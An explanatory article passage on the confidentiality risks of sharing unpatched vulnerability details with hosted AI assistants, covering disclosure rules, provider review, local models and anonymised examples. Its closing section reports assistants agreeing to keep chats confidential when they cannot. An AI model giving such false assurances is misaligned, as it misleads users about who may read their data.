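The kernel's rules allow people to share embargoed details with "trusted individuals in order to develop a fix". They also discourage formatted reports, partly because readers may open them in online viewers, which the maintainers consider unacceptable for a confidential report. An AI service that stores the text seems open to the same objection, yet the rules also include instructions for reporters who use AI assistants. There is no conflict for bugs that AI found, since the maintainers treat those as public. The rules give less guidance to someone who finds a bug by hand and then wants an AI assistant's opinion.

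Many security teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A red label restricts information to the individual recipients, and "amber+strict" restricts it to the recipient's organisation. Pasting a red report into a hosted assistant would be hard to reconcile with the label, even if nobody at the provider opened it. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, mainly covers how software vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. Its current edition dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to contain a rule about chatbots.

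A researcher working under a client contract mainly needs to know whether the AI provider counts as a third party. If it does, and the contract forbids disclosure to third parties without consent, sending the text may breach the contract, whatever the provider does with it afterwards. Zero data retention would lower the risk of a leak but might not prevent the breach. Some contracts permit disclosure to subcontractors or data processors, so the researcher would need to check whether the provider qualifies. The simplest solution is to get the client's written permission, naming the service and the type of account. A testing firm can include this in the document that authorises the test.

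Confidentiality rules also vary between bug bounty programmes. A researcher who breaks them could lose the reward or the legal protection that some programmes offer, so it is safer to ask the programme before pasting a report into an AI tool.

A reviewer could read a conversation about an unpatched vulnerability on the day a monitor flags it, even if the provider has promised not to train on customers' text. Stanley's colleagues pointed out that some business agreements contain that promise, and that new data took about six months to reach public models anyway, which is longer than a 90-day embargo. Both points address the risk of the vulnerability leaking through a public model.

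### The researcher's choices

The researcher with the crash log has at least four ways to reduce the risk:

| Choice | What a reviewer at the provider could learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the product's name and rewrite the code | The type of bug, but probably not where it is | The answer may not apply to the real code |
| Use an account with suitable terms | Anything from nothing to the full text, depending on the terms | Individuals rarely qualify for the best terms |
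| Run a model locally | Nothing | It takes suitable hardware, and the model is usually weaker |
| Wait for the fix | Little that the fix does not already reveal | The answer comes too late to help the maintainer |

Deleting the library's name from the crash log is not enough, because these logs usually contain function names and file paths, and anyone can search public code for a few distinctive lines. Writing a short test program with the same mistake is safer. For example, the program might read an image's width from a file and copy that many bytes into a space that holds only 256. The researcher could ask whether someone who controls the width could take over the program. A monitor might still flag the question, but a reviewer would learn about a common type of bug rather than an unfixed flaw in a particular library. Using a chat without memory of earlier work is also safer, since a stored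 summary could reveal the library's name.

A simplified example may make the analysis less accurate by leaving out a detail that determines whether the bug is exploitable. Whether a stray write is exploitable, for instance, often depends on what lies next to it in memory and how the developers compiled the program.

A researcher whose account has better terms can use the real code. The researcher should check whether the provider stores flagged text, whether its staff can open it, and whether the terms cover the model and features in use. On a personal account, turning off training can stop quality review but not safety review.

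A model that runs on the researcher's own computer avoids the AI provider. It should run without internet access, because an agent with a web search tool could send part of the crash log to a search engine. If the researcher's computer isn't powerful enough, they can rent a machine from a cloud company, but that company then holds the data.

Waiting for the fix makes sense for a blog post or conference talk about the bug, but little sense for finding out whether the bug is dangerous, because the maintainer needs to know that now. Still, the researcher can report the crash without knowing whether it is dangerous. The kernel's maintainers advise people who are unsure whether a bug is a security problem to report it privately, and the image library's maintainer, who knows the code better than the researcher, might well prefer that too.

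For a bug in a widely used library, the best plan is probably to report the crash privately, ask a hosted assistant only about a rewritten example, and use a local model for anything that contains the real code. The researcher should also ask the maintainer not to paste the details into an AI service whose staff may read them. If the local model can't help and the answer is urgent, the next best option is an account under which the provider keeps no readable text. These precautions would be excessive for a minor bug in a program that hardly anyone uses, where an ordinary account is reasonable unless the researcher has promised otherwise.

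### What an assistant can truthfully say

Before pasting the log, the researcher might ask the assistant whether anyone else will read it. The assistant can't truthfully promise that nobody will. In several conversations that 404 Media examined, users asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential, according to International Business Times. An assistant that agrees to such a request falsely reassures the user, because its answer doesn't change what the provider stores or who can open it.

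The assistant also usually can't see the account's terms. It has the conversation and any instructions from the company that deployed it, but normally not the retention settings, the monitor's labels or the access log. A company could include its retention terms in those instructions, and the assistant could then repeat them, although they might be out of date. Without that information, the assistant would be guessing if it said that the chat was private or that a person was reading it.

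An assistant could truthfully answer, "I can't guarantee that nobody will read this. Automated systems may check it, and depending on your account, the provider may store it and let staff or contractors read it in some circumstances." The assistant could add that exploit details are more likely than ordinary questions to trigger a misuse check, and suggest checking the account's data settings or asking whoever manages the employer's contract. It should not invent a probability of human review, since providers have not published one.

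This warning is most useful before the researcher shares the details. If the log is already in the chat, the assistant can suggest deleting the conversation, but it should explain that the provider may keep a flagged copy and that a reviewer may already have read it. The assistant can offer to work from a simplified example rather than refuse to help for the sake of confidentiality, and it can explain which names, paths and lines of code to leave out.
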